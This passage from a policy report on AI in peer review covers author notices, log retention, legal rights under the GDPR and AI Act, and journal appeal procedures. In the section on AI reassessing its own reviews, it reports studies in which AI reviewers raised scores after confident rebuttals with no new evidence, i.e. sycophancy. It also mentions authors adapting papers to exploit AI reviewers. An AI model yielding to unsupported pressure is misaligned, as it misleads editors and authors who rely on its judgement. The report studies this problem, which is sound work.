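| Overrides and reasons | Yes, without names | Yes | Yes |

Showing authors the converted text poses almost no confidentiality risk, since it is their own paper, and they are the people most likely to notice a misplaced root sign. A venue could show them the text at submission and let them report errors before the model evaluates it, which would have prevented the problems with submission 4127.

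Dropped findings are riskier to show to a chair. If EquiReview-R refutes an accusation of data leakage, a chair who reads the accusation in the history may still think a little less of the paper. She doesn't need to see the accusation unless the dispute depends on it.

Prompts are the hardest part of the record to decide on. AAAI withholds its exact prompts, even after the conference, to make it harder for authors to write papers that exploit them. This concern is reasonable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that tests of an AI reviewer can overstate its reliability once authors can observe it, query it and adapt to it. But secrecy also hides bad instructions. A prompt that tells the model to ignore preprints may lead it to overlook the only relevant prior work in a fast-moving field, and authors can't object to a prompt they can't see. A fair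 compromise is to publish the rubric and let an appeals officer who did not write the prompt read its exact text.

### Retention and tampering

Boos proposes storing the exact prompts permanently. Each prompt in that design contains the anonymised manuscript, so the journal would also keep every rejected paper permanently. It would be better to store the instructions and the manuscript separately and delete them on different schedules.

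The venue needs the full record until the appeal deadline has passed and it has closed any open case. After that, it can delete the text of rejected papers, along with any findings, queries and reviews that quote it. It can keep the fingerprints, version numbers, times and outcomes, and the reasons for overrides once it has removed any quotations. In a later dispute, the author can supply the PDF again, and the venue can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same file. The author can't do this for the converted text unless the venue provided a copy, which is another reason to provide one. Venues that want to audit old decisions would have to keep the full record for a sample of papers, preferably with their authors' consent.

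Fingerprints also help to detect tampering. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the fingerprint stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the later fingerprints, so the venue should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside party, such as a timestamping service. A standard protocol for such services has existed since 2001.

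The venue can delete a manuscript without altering the chain, which nobody may alter, if the chain contains only fingerprints and the content is stored elsewhere. A short entry could still be recovered after deletion, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "score: 1" to "score: 10" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software should add a long random string to each entry before it computes the fingerprint, and delete the string together with the content.

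None of this reveals an entry that nobody made. If the software fails to save the converted text, or a chair discusses the AI review by phone and doesn't record it, the chain will still look intact. The venue can prevent the software failure by releasing an AI review only once every entry due by then exists, but it has to rely on the chair to write down what influenced her.

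## Notice, reply and legal rights for authors

Authors can contest an AI evaluation only if they know about it. In the invented example of submission 4127, equation 7 lost part of a root sign when the paper was converted. An author told only that the paper has "an invalid convergence proof" may spend a week rechecking a sound proof. If the rejection letter also states that an AI system reported the flaw from a converted copy, the author can ask for that copy and find the conversion error in minutes.

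### What a notice should contain

A useful notice tells the author that the venue used AI, at which step, what the AI concluded, and whether a person checked the conclusion. For submission 4127 it might read: "An AI system reviewed version 2 of your paper before the decision. It concluded that the proof of Theorem 2 fails because of equation 7. The chair relied on this finding and did not compare equation 7 with your PDF." Venues have good reason to require that last sentence, because most chairs would check the PDF rather than admit they hadn't.

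*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of the recommendations for medical journals from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says that editors, authors and reviewers who use AI at any stage should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. They don't have to disclose what the tool concluded. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* adds that journals should have a policy on AI in review and make authors aware of it. Editors and reviewers also need the authors' explicit permission before they upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality, so in those cases authors know about the AI before it processes their paper. A journal with its own secure system doesn't need to ask.

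The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) pays more attention to human checking. According to slides from EIFL, a library organisation, DOAJ recommends that journals disclose their use of AI tools, validate the tools and have people check the results. A journal could make this disclosure in one paragraph on its website, which would tell authors that people check the AI's output in general, but not whether anyone checked the output on their own paper. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), addresses editors as well as authors and reviewers. According to Scholastica, a company that sells software to journals, EASE wants journals to disclose editorial AI use in their communications with authors as well as on their websites. A decision letter is the obvious place to tell authors.

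Preprint review services organise reviews of papers that authors have posted publicly, often before any journal has seen them. One such service, PREreview, announced in its *platform news 7 march 2025* (2025) that reviewers could now declare whether they had used AI to generate new ideas for a review. The declaration doesn't cover translation, dictation or language editing. This distinction is sensible because authors need to know where a criticism came from, but have little need to know who corrected its grammar. However, the declaration depends on reviewers' honesty, and some reviewers at ICML 2026 admitted to ignoring an outright ban on AI use.

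A 2025 guide, *Best Practices for preprint peer review services in the use of AI*, is meant for the services and for journals that organise peer review, not for individual reviewers. This is the right audience, because only the service knows every step at which it used AI. The guide describes itself as perhaps "partially applicable" to services that rely on AI alone, without human oversight, although authors who use those services need a notice most.

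AAAI-26 gave authors more than any of these rules require. It clearly labeled the AI review and sent authors the full text, which supported each point with specifics. But it did not tell them whether anyone had checked the review, and authors whose papers were rejected in Phase 1 received the review together with the decision.

### Replying before the decision

AAAI did not update AI reviews after a rebuttal, so any false claim stayed in the file and the human reviewers had to weigh it against the reply. In its answer on how authors can contest an AI review, AAAI also mentions the comment field for senior committee members. This suggests that authors could use the field to flag major issues, though AAAI doesn't state who may use it.

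An author who ignored the AI review to save time would have risked missing important points. In the survey by Biswas and colleagues, 34.4% of responding authors agreed that the AI review had raised important points missing from the human reviews, and 37.6% disagreed.

Replies seldom change human reviewers' scores. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025 in which 75–81% of scores stayed the same after the rebuttal, 17–23% rose and about 1% fell. The most common change was from 5 to 6, from borderline to acceptable, so a reply can still decide a close case. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that clarifications backed by evidence can help, while evasive or generic defences tend to leave the score unchanged. Bare agreement or disagreement can also be associated with a rise, so human reviewers don't respond to evidence alone. The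 initial score and the other reviewers' scores, which authors can do little about, were among the strongest predictors.

Bhargava and colleagues would let authors reply much earlier. Their proposed workflow, which they have not tried at a journal, gives every author a short right of response:

1. The journal's own AI system reviews the paper as soon as it arrives.
2. The authors read the AI review. Within a short period they either withdraw the paper or write a brief response that corrects the AI's mistakes and addresses its other points.
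3. The manuscript stays exactly as submitted. The response is an attachment and not a revision.
4. Human reviewers receive the manuscript, the AI review and the response together.
5. The reviewers report to the editor, who decides.

If the AI flags a comparison as missing when it is in the last row of a table, every reviewer now sees the error and the correction at the same time.

Freezing the manuscript prevents authors from repeatedly revising it until the AI evaluates it favorably. However, an author who acknowledges a wrong sign in an equation must send reviewers the uncorrected manuscript with a note about the error. This drawback seems acceptable because everyone then discusses the same text.

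Responding could take authors considerable time. *Management Science*, which published the proposal, received 5,735 submissions in 2025. If each response took three hours, authors would spend about 17,000 hours a year on them. The mathematical model behind the proposal includes only reviewers' time, but Bhargava and colleagues want journals to track the burden on authors and to change the AI's instructions if the issues it raises don't predict editorial outcomes.

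Bhargava and colleagues expect AI reviews to speed up desk rejections, but they don't specify whether an editor has to read the authors' response before a desk rejection. If editors don't have to, the authors most at risk from a false claim in the AI review could lose their right of response. Under their workflow, reviewers would also see the AI's opinion before forming their own, unless the journal had them record a first view before opening the AI review and the authors' response together.

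### Whether an AI should reassess its own review

An AI system could read the author's reply and revise its review in a few minutes for very little money. If the author points to the last row of the table, the system could withdraw its criticism before any human relied on it. But it might withdraw a correct criticism just as readily, because language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy.

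Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested whether a confident rebuttal with no new evidence would change AI reviewers' scores. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed 100 papers from ICLR 2025, 25 from each of its four decision categories, and then received such a rebuttal for each paper. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none. The average rise was 0.53 points on a ten-point scale, and rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones. An ideal reviewer would not have changed any scores. The experiment did not include well-founded rebuttals, so it can't show whether the models would have raised scores more for good evidence than for confidence.

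*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that. It gave 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions to AI reviewers with different personas, such as a theorist who emphasises formal rigour and an empiricist who emphasises experiments. Another AI agent, playing the author, wrote a rebuttal to the reviews, and the reviewers then responded. The table compares the AI reviewers' verdicts with ICLR's decisions.

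| AI reviewer | Accepted by ICLR: share the AI also accepted, without and with rebuttal | Rejected by ICLR: share the AI also rejected, without and with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76.0% / 88.0% | 68.4% / 44.5% |
| Pedagogical | 48.7% / 76.3% | 88.8% / 49.8% |
| Empiricist | 45.4% / 73.5% | 87.1% / 48.5% |

(The paper labels these columns as false-positive and false-negative rates, but its accuracy figures work out only if they are rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection.)

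Rebuttals made the AI reviewers more generous to every kind of paper and reduced their overall accuracy by about eight percentage points. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy. The reviewers did seem slightly more receptive to rebuttals for deserving papers. Among papers that an AI reviewer rejected without a rebuttal, adding one reversed the decision for a net 50–54% of those that ICLR had accepted and 35–44% of those it had rejected. An AI wrote all the rebuttals, and real authors may argue better or worse.

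Revising the paper raises AI scores too. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), rejected human-written papers gained an average of 0.36 points after revisions based on the AI's reviews, and AI-written papers gained 0.30. A rise after a revision is easier to defend than a rise after an empty reply, because the paper has changed. But 5% of the human-written papers were still not accepted after five rounds of revision, while all the AI-written ones had been accepted by the third round of submissions. An author who keeps trying to satisfy an AI reviewer may therefore face a preference that no revision will remove.

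The way an AI reviewer receives an author's reply can also affect its judgment. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models side with a counterargument more often when a user sends it as a follow-up than when they see both arguments at once. Detailed reasoning made the models easier to persuade even when its conclusion was wrong, and casually worded feedback swayed them more than formal criticism. A venue that wants an AI to reassess a criticism should therefore not paste the reply into the original conversation. It could instead give the model the criticism, the reply and the relevant page in a new conversation, without indicating who wrote what.

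*DIAGPaper* (2026) has an AI "author" challenge each criticism from an AI reviewer before anyone reads the review. The AI author rates how justified the criticism is and how strong the evidence from the paper is. The exchange ends if the AI author gives a valid answer with substantial evidence that the reviewer can't counter, if both agree that the criticism is partly valid, or if the combined score for validity and evidence is too low after three rounds. This may remove some false criticisms, but it doesn't replace the real author, who knows things about the work that aren't in the paper.

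A venue could test how well a system judges author replies before relying on it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces Rebuttal Bench, a set of tasks built from published peer reviews and author responses. For each concern a reviewer raised, the system must decide whether the response resolved, partly resolved, failed to resolve or deflected it, and identify the kind of evidence the author supplied. In some cases, the author offers a weaker experiment than the reviewer requested. In others, the reviewer later says they are satisfied, but the system is told not to treat that as proof that the response resolved the concern.

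An AI can also be wrong to uphold its evaluation. If submission 4127's author replied that the root covers t + 1, a model that checked only the converted text would find that it doesn't and reject a correct reply. Reassessment needs the original PDF, and preferably a person who can look at it.

On this evidence, an AI should not change a score or recommendation after a reply. It could help by sorting the replies, for example by marking a criticism as "disputed, with evidence on page 5", and leave a person to decide whether to remove the criticism. No one should ever ignore a reply only because the AI thinks it has failed.

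### What the law covers

The rules above are mostly voluntary. European and British law give people enforceable rights against some automated decisions, although the laws' drafters were thinking of loans and jobs, not peer review. The table shows what applies when no person has seriously considered the case.

| Decision | EU data-protection law (Article 22) | UK data-protection law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
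| AI rejects a paper | Arguable, but the effect on the author may be too small | Arguable, for the same reason | Not on the list of high-risk uses |
| AI refuses a grant | Plausible, especially if the applicant's job depends on it | Plausible | Probably not on the list |
| AI score eliminates a researcher from a job competition | Very likely | Very likely | On the list, with the main duties from December 2027 |

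No published ruling appears to settle the question in either of the first two rows, or to apply these rules to scoring researchers for academic jobs.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

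An author would first have to show that the AI evaluation used their personal data. The best precedent is *Nowak* (C-434/16), in which the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, are the candidate's personal data. A paper and its review seem comparable to these, at least if the paper has only a few authors. Hiding the authors' names from the AI probably makes little difference if the venue knows who submitted each paper.

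The decision must also be solely automated. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in 2023 and found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of certain drivers was little more than symbolic. AAAI-26 is probably outside Article 22, because people read the papers and made the decisions. Article 22 might apply to a funder whose staff approve every AI rejection without reading it.

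Finally, the effect has to be significant. A rejected author can usually submit the paper elsewhere, so many rejections would not qualify, though one that prevents a doctoral student from earning their degree might. Losing a grant can end a researcher's employment. The case is much clearer for jobs, because the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

If Article 22 covers paper rejections, an author's explicit consent could make Boos's opt-in "AI-authorized rejection" lawful. The author would still have the right to have a person intervene, but Boos's design offers only resubmission under the default policy.

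Authors may find the GDPR's general right of access more useful, because it applies even when people make the decision. If an AI review is personal data, as *Nowak* suggests, the author can ask for a copy, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. The right might also cover AI summaries that a venue shows only to its committee, though no court appears to have decided that either. The organisation may withhold information to protect other people's rights.

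The GDPR applies to organisations based in the EU and to some outside it that offer services to people there. It is debatable whether an American conference that accepts European submissions offers such a service. The GDPR also lets EU countries make exemptions for academic expression, which a journal might invoke. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when automated decisions are allowed.

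#### Scores and explanations: SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case arose after a bank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

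The closest academic parallel is a university that pays a company to score researchers and shortlists only those above a threshold. The company might be the decision-maker under Article 22, even though a university committee formally makes the decision. The same could apply if a funder nearly always follows an outside company's triage scores, although a grant is not always a contract with the researcher personally. The ruling is harder to apply to papers, particularly if the AI writes a review without a score. The Court has not decided how strongly a journal or funder would have to rely on an AI evaluation for Article 22 to apply.

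*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

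This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. A researcher rejected for a job by an automated score would have a strong claim to it. A refused grant applicant would have a plausible claim, and a rejected author a doubtful one. If the right did apply, a venue could not refuse an explanation simply because its prompts are secret. But it might struggle to give a truthful one, since the reasons a language model generates for a score may have little to do with how it produced the score. The Court has not decided what explanation would be sufficient when a language model is used.

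#### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

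A British funder could therefore let an AI refuse grants, but a refused applicant covered by the Act could demand that a person look at the case. The same would hold for a researcher whom an AI rejects for a job. An author whose paper is rejected would still have to show that the decision had a significant effect on them. UK courts may consider the two credit-scoring rulings but don't have to follow them, because the Court of Justice issued both after Britain left the EU.

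#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or influences promotions, so it would plausibly cover a university that ranks applicants by an AI's assessment of their papers. The list doesn't mention peer review. It also includes AI that determines eligibility for essential public benefits, but a research grant is unlikely to count as one.

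Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and tell the people affected that it is using the system. Article 86 gives someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human made the decision with the AI's help.

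These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so a job applicant might argue that it already applies. No court appears to have decided whether it can apply before the rules it depends on.

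Bhargava and colleagues say their workflow is consistent with the Act's mandates because humans make the final decisions. That may well be true, but the Act doesn't clearly require a journal to keep a human in charge of its decisions on papers. An author who wants that guarantee has to look for it in the journal's own rules.

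## How appeals work in conventional peer review

Journals wrote most of their appeal rules to address mistakes by human editors and reviewers. A rejected author who appeals may get a fresh review of the paper or only a check that the journal followed its procedures. If the journal checks only the procedure, a rejection can stand even if another expert would have accepted the paper. Many journals offer something in between, correcting specific factual errors but not reconsidering whether the paper is important enough to publish.

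### Grounds for an appeal

Even journals from the same publisher accept different grounds for appeal. According to Cambridge University Press' *Review process*, the co-editors of one journal consider an appeal only if the author has evidence that an editor or reviewer made a significant factual error or badly misunderstood the manuscript, or that something compromised the integrity of the decision. Cambridge University Press' *Journal policies* for *Philosophy of Science* are stricter and require authors to show that the journal did not follow its own policies, for example because a reviewer hid a conflict of interest or learned who the author was. An author whose reviewer honestly misread a theorem could appeal to the first journal but apparently not to the second.

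Authors usually cannot appeal against judgements of quality. The Association for Symbolic Logic's *Appeals of Editorial Decisions* (2024) gives editors the last word on a paper's exposition, subject matter and importance. It allows appeals only against a specific factual claim that was crucial to the decision, or on grounds of bias or conflict of interest. The American Marketing Association considers even the complaint that a paper used inappropriate methods a matter of judgement, so authors cannot appeal against it.

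The journal *Molecular Ecology* is more open to disputes about methods. In The Molecular Ecologist's *When should you make a complaint?* (2011), one of its editors lists the arguments authors make and how they fare. Authors almost never help their case by pointing out that two of the three reviewers loved the paper, that the journal published a similar one years ago, or that they submitted the wrong dataset by accident. Accusing a rival of having written the worst report doesn't help either, and such guesses are mostly wrong. The editors look again if a reviewer demanded an analysis already in the paper, or if the author can prove that a supposedly fundamental flaw isn't one. The rejection may still stand if the paper had other serious problems.

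Taylor & Francis, a large publisher, also accepts appeals based on new data. In *Peer review appeals and complaints from authors*, it asks for strong evidence or new information that answers the reviewers' comments. An appeal based on new data is a request to consider a better paper, because the new data can't show that the editor was wrong to reject the original.

Some decisions cannot be appealed. The *American Political Science Review* excludes desk rejections from appeal. JMIR Publications, which publishes journals on digital health, excludes rejections that follow a finding of misconduct, according to its *How to submit an appeal*.

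### From filing to outcome

*Marketing Science* has one of the most detailed procedures, which its publisher sets out in INFORMS's *The Appeals Process*. Suppose a reviewer claims that a paper on pricing ignores competitors' prices, although the paper's model includes them. An appeal would go through these steps:

1. The authors wait at least 30 days after the decision, but no more than 180, and email the editor-in-chief with every co-author copied in.
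2. They quote each false statement and explain why it is wrong. They also name three of the journal's associate or senior editors who are qualified to judge the paper and have no conflict of interest. They may not discuss the case with any of the three.
3. The editor-in-chief checks that the appeal rests only on well-documented errors. If the authors merely feel that the reviewers failed to appreciate their work, it ends here.
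4. The editor-in-chief picks one of the three at random, leaving out anyone who handled the paper the first time. This "appeals judge" examines the facts and writes a report without knowing who the authors are.
5. The editor-in-chief makes a final decision and sends it to the authors with the judge's report. If the appeal succeeds, the journal may accept the paper, invite a revision or let the authors submit it again.

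Authors may not approach the editors informally, whatever their standing in the field. Drawing the judge at random also makes it harder for them to choose a friendly one, although they pick all three candidates.

Other journals set very different deadlines and send appeals to different people. *Operations Research*, also from INFORMS, has its own version of *The Appeals Process*. The American Political Science Association describes its journal's rules in *Appeals Process*, and the *Journal of Medical Toxicology* publishes its rules in ACMT's *JTM Appeals Process for Authors*.

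| Publisher and journal | When authors can appeal | Who hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| INFORMS, *Marketing Science* | 30 to 180 days after the decision | An editor drawn at random from three that the authors name |
| INFORMS, *Operations Research* | Within eight weeks | The area editor or editor-in-chief |
| APSA, *American Political Science Review* | Within 60 days | The ethics editor, then the original handling editor |
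| ACMT, *Journal of Medical Toxicology* | Within 30 days | The editor-in-chief or an associate editor, or an uninvolved board member if neither is available |

The *Journal of Medical Toxicology*'s deadline for appeals falls at about the time when *Marketing Science* first allows authors to complain. A waiting period gives angry authors time to calm down, while a short deadline lets the journal close its files. The *Molecular Ecology* editor also recommends waiting, but only for a few days.

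Under Springer Nature's *Appeals and Complaints*, the editor-in-chief or handling editor reads the author's argument and the reviewers' reports, then chooses one of three outcomes: the rejection stands, the journal seeks another independent opinion, or "the appeal should be considered". The third presumably means that the journal reopens the paper, since the editor has already considered the appeal by that point. The decision is final in every case. Authors can take unresolved ethics complaints to COPE, but the policy offers no outside route for appealing a rejection.

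The outcome of an appeal is normally final. Taylor & Francis allows one appeal per article, after which the editor may confirm the rejection, invite a revised manuscript or ask for another peer or statistical review. At JMIR Publications, a successful appeal leads to a full re-evaluation of the manuscript and how the journal handled it, usually by a second board member or a panel of editors, and the result is final.

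The *Physical Review* journals of the American Physical Society (APS) let authors appeal twice. According to *The Scientific Publication Process*, a set of University of Illinois course slides, an author can appeal to the editor after up to three rounds of peer review, and a member of the editorial board then reviews the paper. APS calls its board members "arbiters of author appeals". If this appeal fails, the author can appeal to the editor-in-chief, but only on procedural grounds. This division makes sense because a board member from the right field can judge the physics, while an editor-in-chief responsible for all of physics is better placed to judge whether the paper was reviewed fairly.

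The American Astronomical Society limits its last level of appeal in a similar way. Under AAS Journals' *Complaints Procedure*, authors can take a dispute to a Publications Committee, whose ruling is final. But the committee cannot override an editor-in-chief's decision to accept or reject a paper, so a rejection could stand even if the committee agreed that the editors had mishandled the case.

### Complaints at conferences

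Conference schedules leave little time for appeals. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises peer review for computational linguistics conferences, works in two-month cycles. The *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) require three reviews and a meta-review for every paper in each cycle. *Marketing Science*'s waiting period for authors would take up half a cycle.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) lets authors complain about a review before anyone decides on the paper. According to its website, authors have been able since October 2024 to report common problems, such as a rude review or one that calls the work "not novel" without citing any earlier work. The area chair judges whether the complaint has merit and takes it into account in the meta-review. Authors can also report a faulty meta-review to senior area chairs. A complaint therefore goes to someone more senior than the person it concerns, which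 many journals don't guarantee.

Before ARR introduced its form, the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics let authors flag certain kinds of bad review. The organisers added the list of kinds to *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies* (2023) only after authors had begun responding to their reviews, partly because people had asked for it.

In an account of submitting to ARR, gucci-j (2025) describes reviewers who raise entirely new objections to a resubmitted paper, against ARR's guidelines, and recommends using the form to report them. Such a report is closer to a reply than to an appeal, because it can stop a bad review from counting but doesn't let the author reopen a conference's decision.

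### Appeals to funders

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepts four grounds for an appeal, which it lists in NIH's *Appeals of Initial Scientific Review*:

- evidence that a reviewer was biased
- a reviewer's conflict of interest
- a lack of suitable expertise on the panel
- a factual error that could have substantially changed the outcome

Lack of expertise is an unusual ground for appeal because the applicant can argue that nobody on the panel understood the method, and doesn't have to prove any particular statement false. Factual error is harder to establish than it looks, because the applicant has to show both that the reviewer was wrong and that the mistake mattered. NIH does not accept an appeal that rests only on a difference of scientific opinion.

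An applicant who disputes an NIH review first talks to the program officer, the NIH official responsible for the application. Many disputes are meant to end there. If the dispute continues, the applicant can send a formal letter, which NIH acknowledges within 10 days. The applicant's university has to agree to the appeal. Otherwise, according to NIAMS, NIH's institute for arthritis and skin diseases, the letter counts only as a "grievance" and may never reach the institute's advisory council. The council hears formal appeals, as *Appeals Policy and Procedures for Applicants* describes for NHLBI, the heart, lung and blood institute. Some funding calls allow no appeals, according to NIAID, the institute for infectious diseases.

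Appeals rarely succeed. In an older version of the procedure, archived in 2009, NIAID told its staff that council members seldom overturn a panel's results and usually advise the investigator to apply again. A researcher who can reapply may therefore gain little from a formal appeal except a record that something went wrong.

Appeals in Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, cover only procedure. Article 30 of the programme's regulation lets applicants request an "evaluation review" if the funder did not apply the evaluation procedure correctly, but the review may not reconsider the proposal's merits. EIT Manufacturing's *Appeal and redress procedure* (2022) restates this article for one EU-backed funding body. The project coordinator normally has 30 calendar days to request a review, according to UKRO (2024), an office that advises British institutions on European funding.

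It isn't entirely clear which side of this line a factual mistake falls on. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog's *All actions* (2024), which answers applicants' questions about one part of the programme, mentions "a procedural failing or a factual error" as possible reasons for a request. If an evaluator wrote that a proposal had no travel budget when there was one on page 30, the applicant could argue that the evaluator had not evaluated the proposal as submitted, but an applicant who merely thinks that 3 out of 5 was too low has no grounds for a request.

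Applicants can also go to court. In 2023, Radical-Consulting, a German company, and its partners asked the EU's General Court to annul the rejection of their proposal for computing applications and the refusal of an evaluation review. The court ruled more than two years later, in February 2026 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). The court leaves the science largely to the funder. In an October 2025 judgment, available from the legal database Lexploria, it said its review of complex scientific evaluations is limited to matters such as breaches of procedure and the duty to give reasons.

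### How many authors appeal and how many succeed

The best figures come from the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (CMAJ), which tells authors in its rejection letters that they can appeal. *Factors Associated With Outcomes of Appeals of Manuscripts Initially Rejected*, by Stanbrook, Charlebois and colleagues, covers every appeal over a research paper the journal rejected from 2007 to 2024. The journal rejected 13,419 papers in that time, and authors appealed 616 (4.6%) of those decisions. Editors granted 214 appeals and eventually published 58 of the papers.

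The reversal rate, the share of appeals that change the original decision, is therefore 34.7% if reopening a paper counts as a change, or 9.4% if only publishing it does. Stanbrook and colleagues warn that an author who hears that a third of appeals succeed may expect far too much. Still, 9.4% is not low for a journal that rejected about 93.5% of everything it received.

*Molecular Ecology*'s editor estimated in 2011 that the journal overturned about one in 50 rejections. CMAJ reopened about one in 63 rejections and published about one in 230 rejected papers after an appeal. The two journals' rates are therefore close if "overturned" means reopened, but *Molecular Ecology*'s is higher if it means published.

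*Gender imbalances in the editorial activities of a selective journal* (Seidel Malkinson, Terhune and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors appealed decisions on 3.4% of 24,018 initial submissions and 6.6% of 6,289 full submissions to the biology journal *eLife* between 2017 and 2019. These percentages include submissions that the journal did not reject, so the share of rejected authors who appealed must have been higher. In contrast, *Nursing Reports* received no appeals in 2021. Its editor thought this might be good news but worried that authors had felt unwilling to challenge wrong decisions.

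CMAJ's editors were most likely to grant an appeal if the paper had gone through peer review but they had not discussed it before rejecting it. Editorial discussion may catch some mistakes before the author sees them, or make editors less willing to reverse a decision. Appeals were also more likely to succeed if the rejection letter had included something positive about the paper.

Other differences are harder to justify. If an appeal from a Canadian author had a 50% chance of success, an otherwise similar appeal from an author abroad would have a chance of about 28%. This may not be prejudice, since a Canadian journal may have good reasons to prefer research from Canada. Success also depended on which editor handled the appeal. For a typical pair of editors, the odds of success were 1.9 times as high with the more lenient one. Near the journal's average success rate, that is the difference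 between a chance of roughly 28% and one of 42%. The study's four authors all work for CMAJ, and three had taken part in some of the decisions.

There is much less information on how long appeals take. An evaluation review usually takes four months, according to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie blog. Journals often don't commit to a timeframe, and Cambridge University Press' *Review process* warns that an appeal to one of its journals may take "a substantial period of time".

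### Who appeals

If confident authors appeal more often than others, an appeal system will correct more of the mistakes made in judging their work. The most detailed evidence is old and covers only 37 appeals, which Becky Pettit received as editor of the sociology journal *Social Problems* during her term up to 2013. She compared them with a three-month sample of submissions.

| Author's position | Share of submissions | Share of appeals | Appeals from men | Appeals from women |
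|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student, postdoc, lecturer or other | 40% | 11% | 3 | 1 |
| Assistant professor | 21% | 43% | 10 | 6 |
| Associate professor | 20% | 14% | 3 | 2 |
| Full professor | 20% | 32% | 11 | 1 |

Women and men submitted almost equal numbers of papers, but men sent 27 of the 37 appeals. If both were equally likely to appeal, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming that each appeal came from a different person. The gap was widest among full professors.

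Assistant professors appealed even more, relative to their submissions, than full professors did, so seniority alone does not explain the pattern. Assistant professors may appeal because they have more to lose, since many of them need publications to get a permanent job. But students and postdocs, who also need publications, hardly appealed.

Pettit's impression was that appeals rarely contained new information and often questioned whether she or the reviewers were qualified to judge the work. She did not report which appeals succeeded. If appeals from senior men mostly failed, they took up her time but gave those men no advantage.

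Knowledge of how journals work may matter as much as confidence. *Geographical Disparities in Navigating Rejection in Scientific Publications* (Chen, Rider and colleagues) followed 126,000 papers that physics journals rejected from 2018 to 2022. Authors at Western institutions were 6.7% more likely to publish a rejected paper elsewhere than other authors whose papers had received similar reviews. Experience with publishing and Western co-authors seemed to explain much of the difference. The study did not look at appeals, but authors who don't know how to interpret a rejection letter are also unlikely to know how to appeal.

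Some journals try to remove the advantage of status. *Marketing Science* hides the authors' names from the appeals judge. The Society for Financial Studies (SFS) requires an anonymous letter and tells authors not to email the editor, so that every appeal goes through the same process. These rules can prevent favoritism toward famous authors, but they don't make a postdoc who is nervous about appealing more likely to do so. SFS also charges $700 per appeal, which may deter the authors who can least afford it.

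### Editors who judge their own decisions

Some journals send appeals to someone new, so a contributor to the Academy of Management's ethics pages (2016) overstated the problem in complaining that authors have no appeals board to turn to if an editor bears a grudge against them, their university or their school of thought. But many journals don't send appeals to someone new. At one Cambridge journal, the editor-in-chief reviews every appeal and makes the final decision (Cambridge University Press, *Review process*). At *The Plant Cell*, a botany journal, an appeal typically goes back to the editors who discussed the paper before rejecting it, and new board members join if necessary. *Behind the scenes at The Plant Cell* describes reversals as occasional.

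The original editor has the advantage of knowing the case. If a reviewer overlooked an analysis on page 12, the editor who read the reports can confirm this in minutes, while someone new has to read everything first. Having the original editor handle the appeal works well for obvious mistakes, which editors can admit without much embarrassment, but badly when the author's complaint is about the editor.

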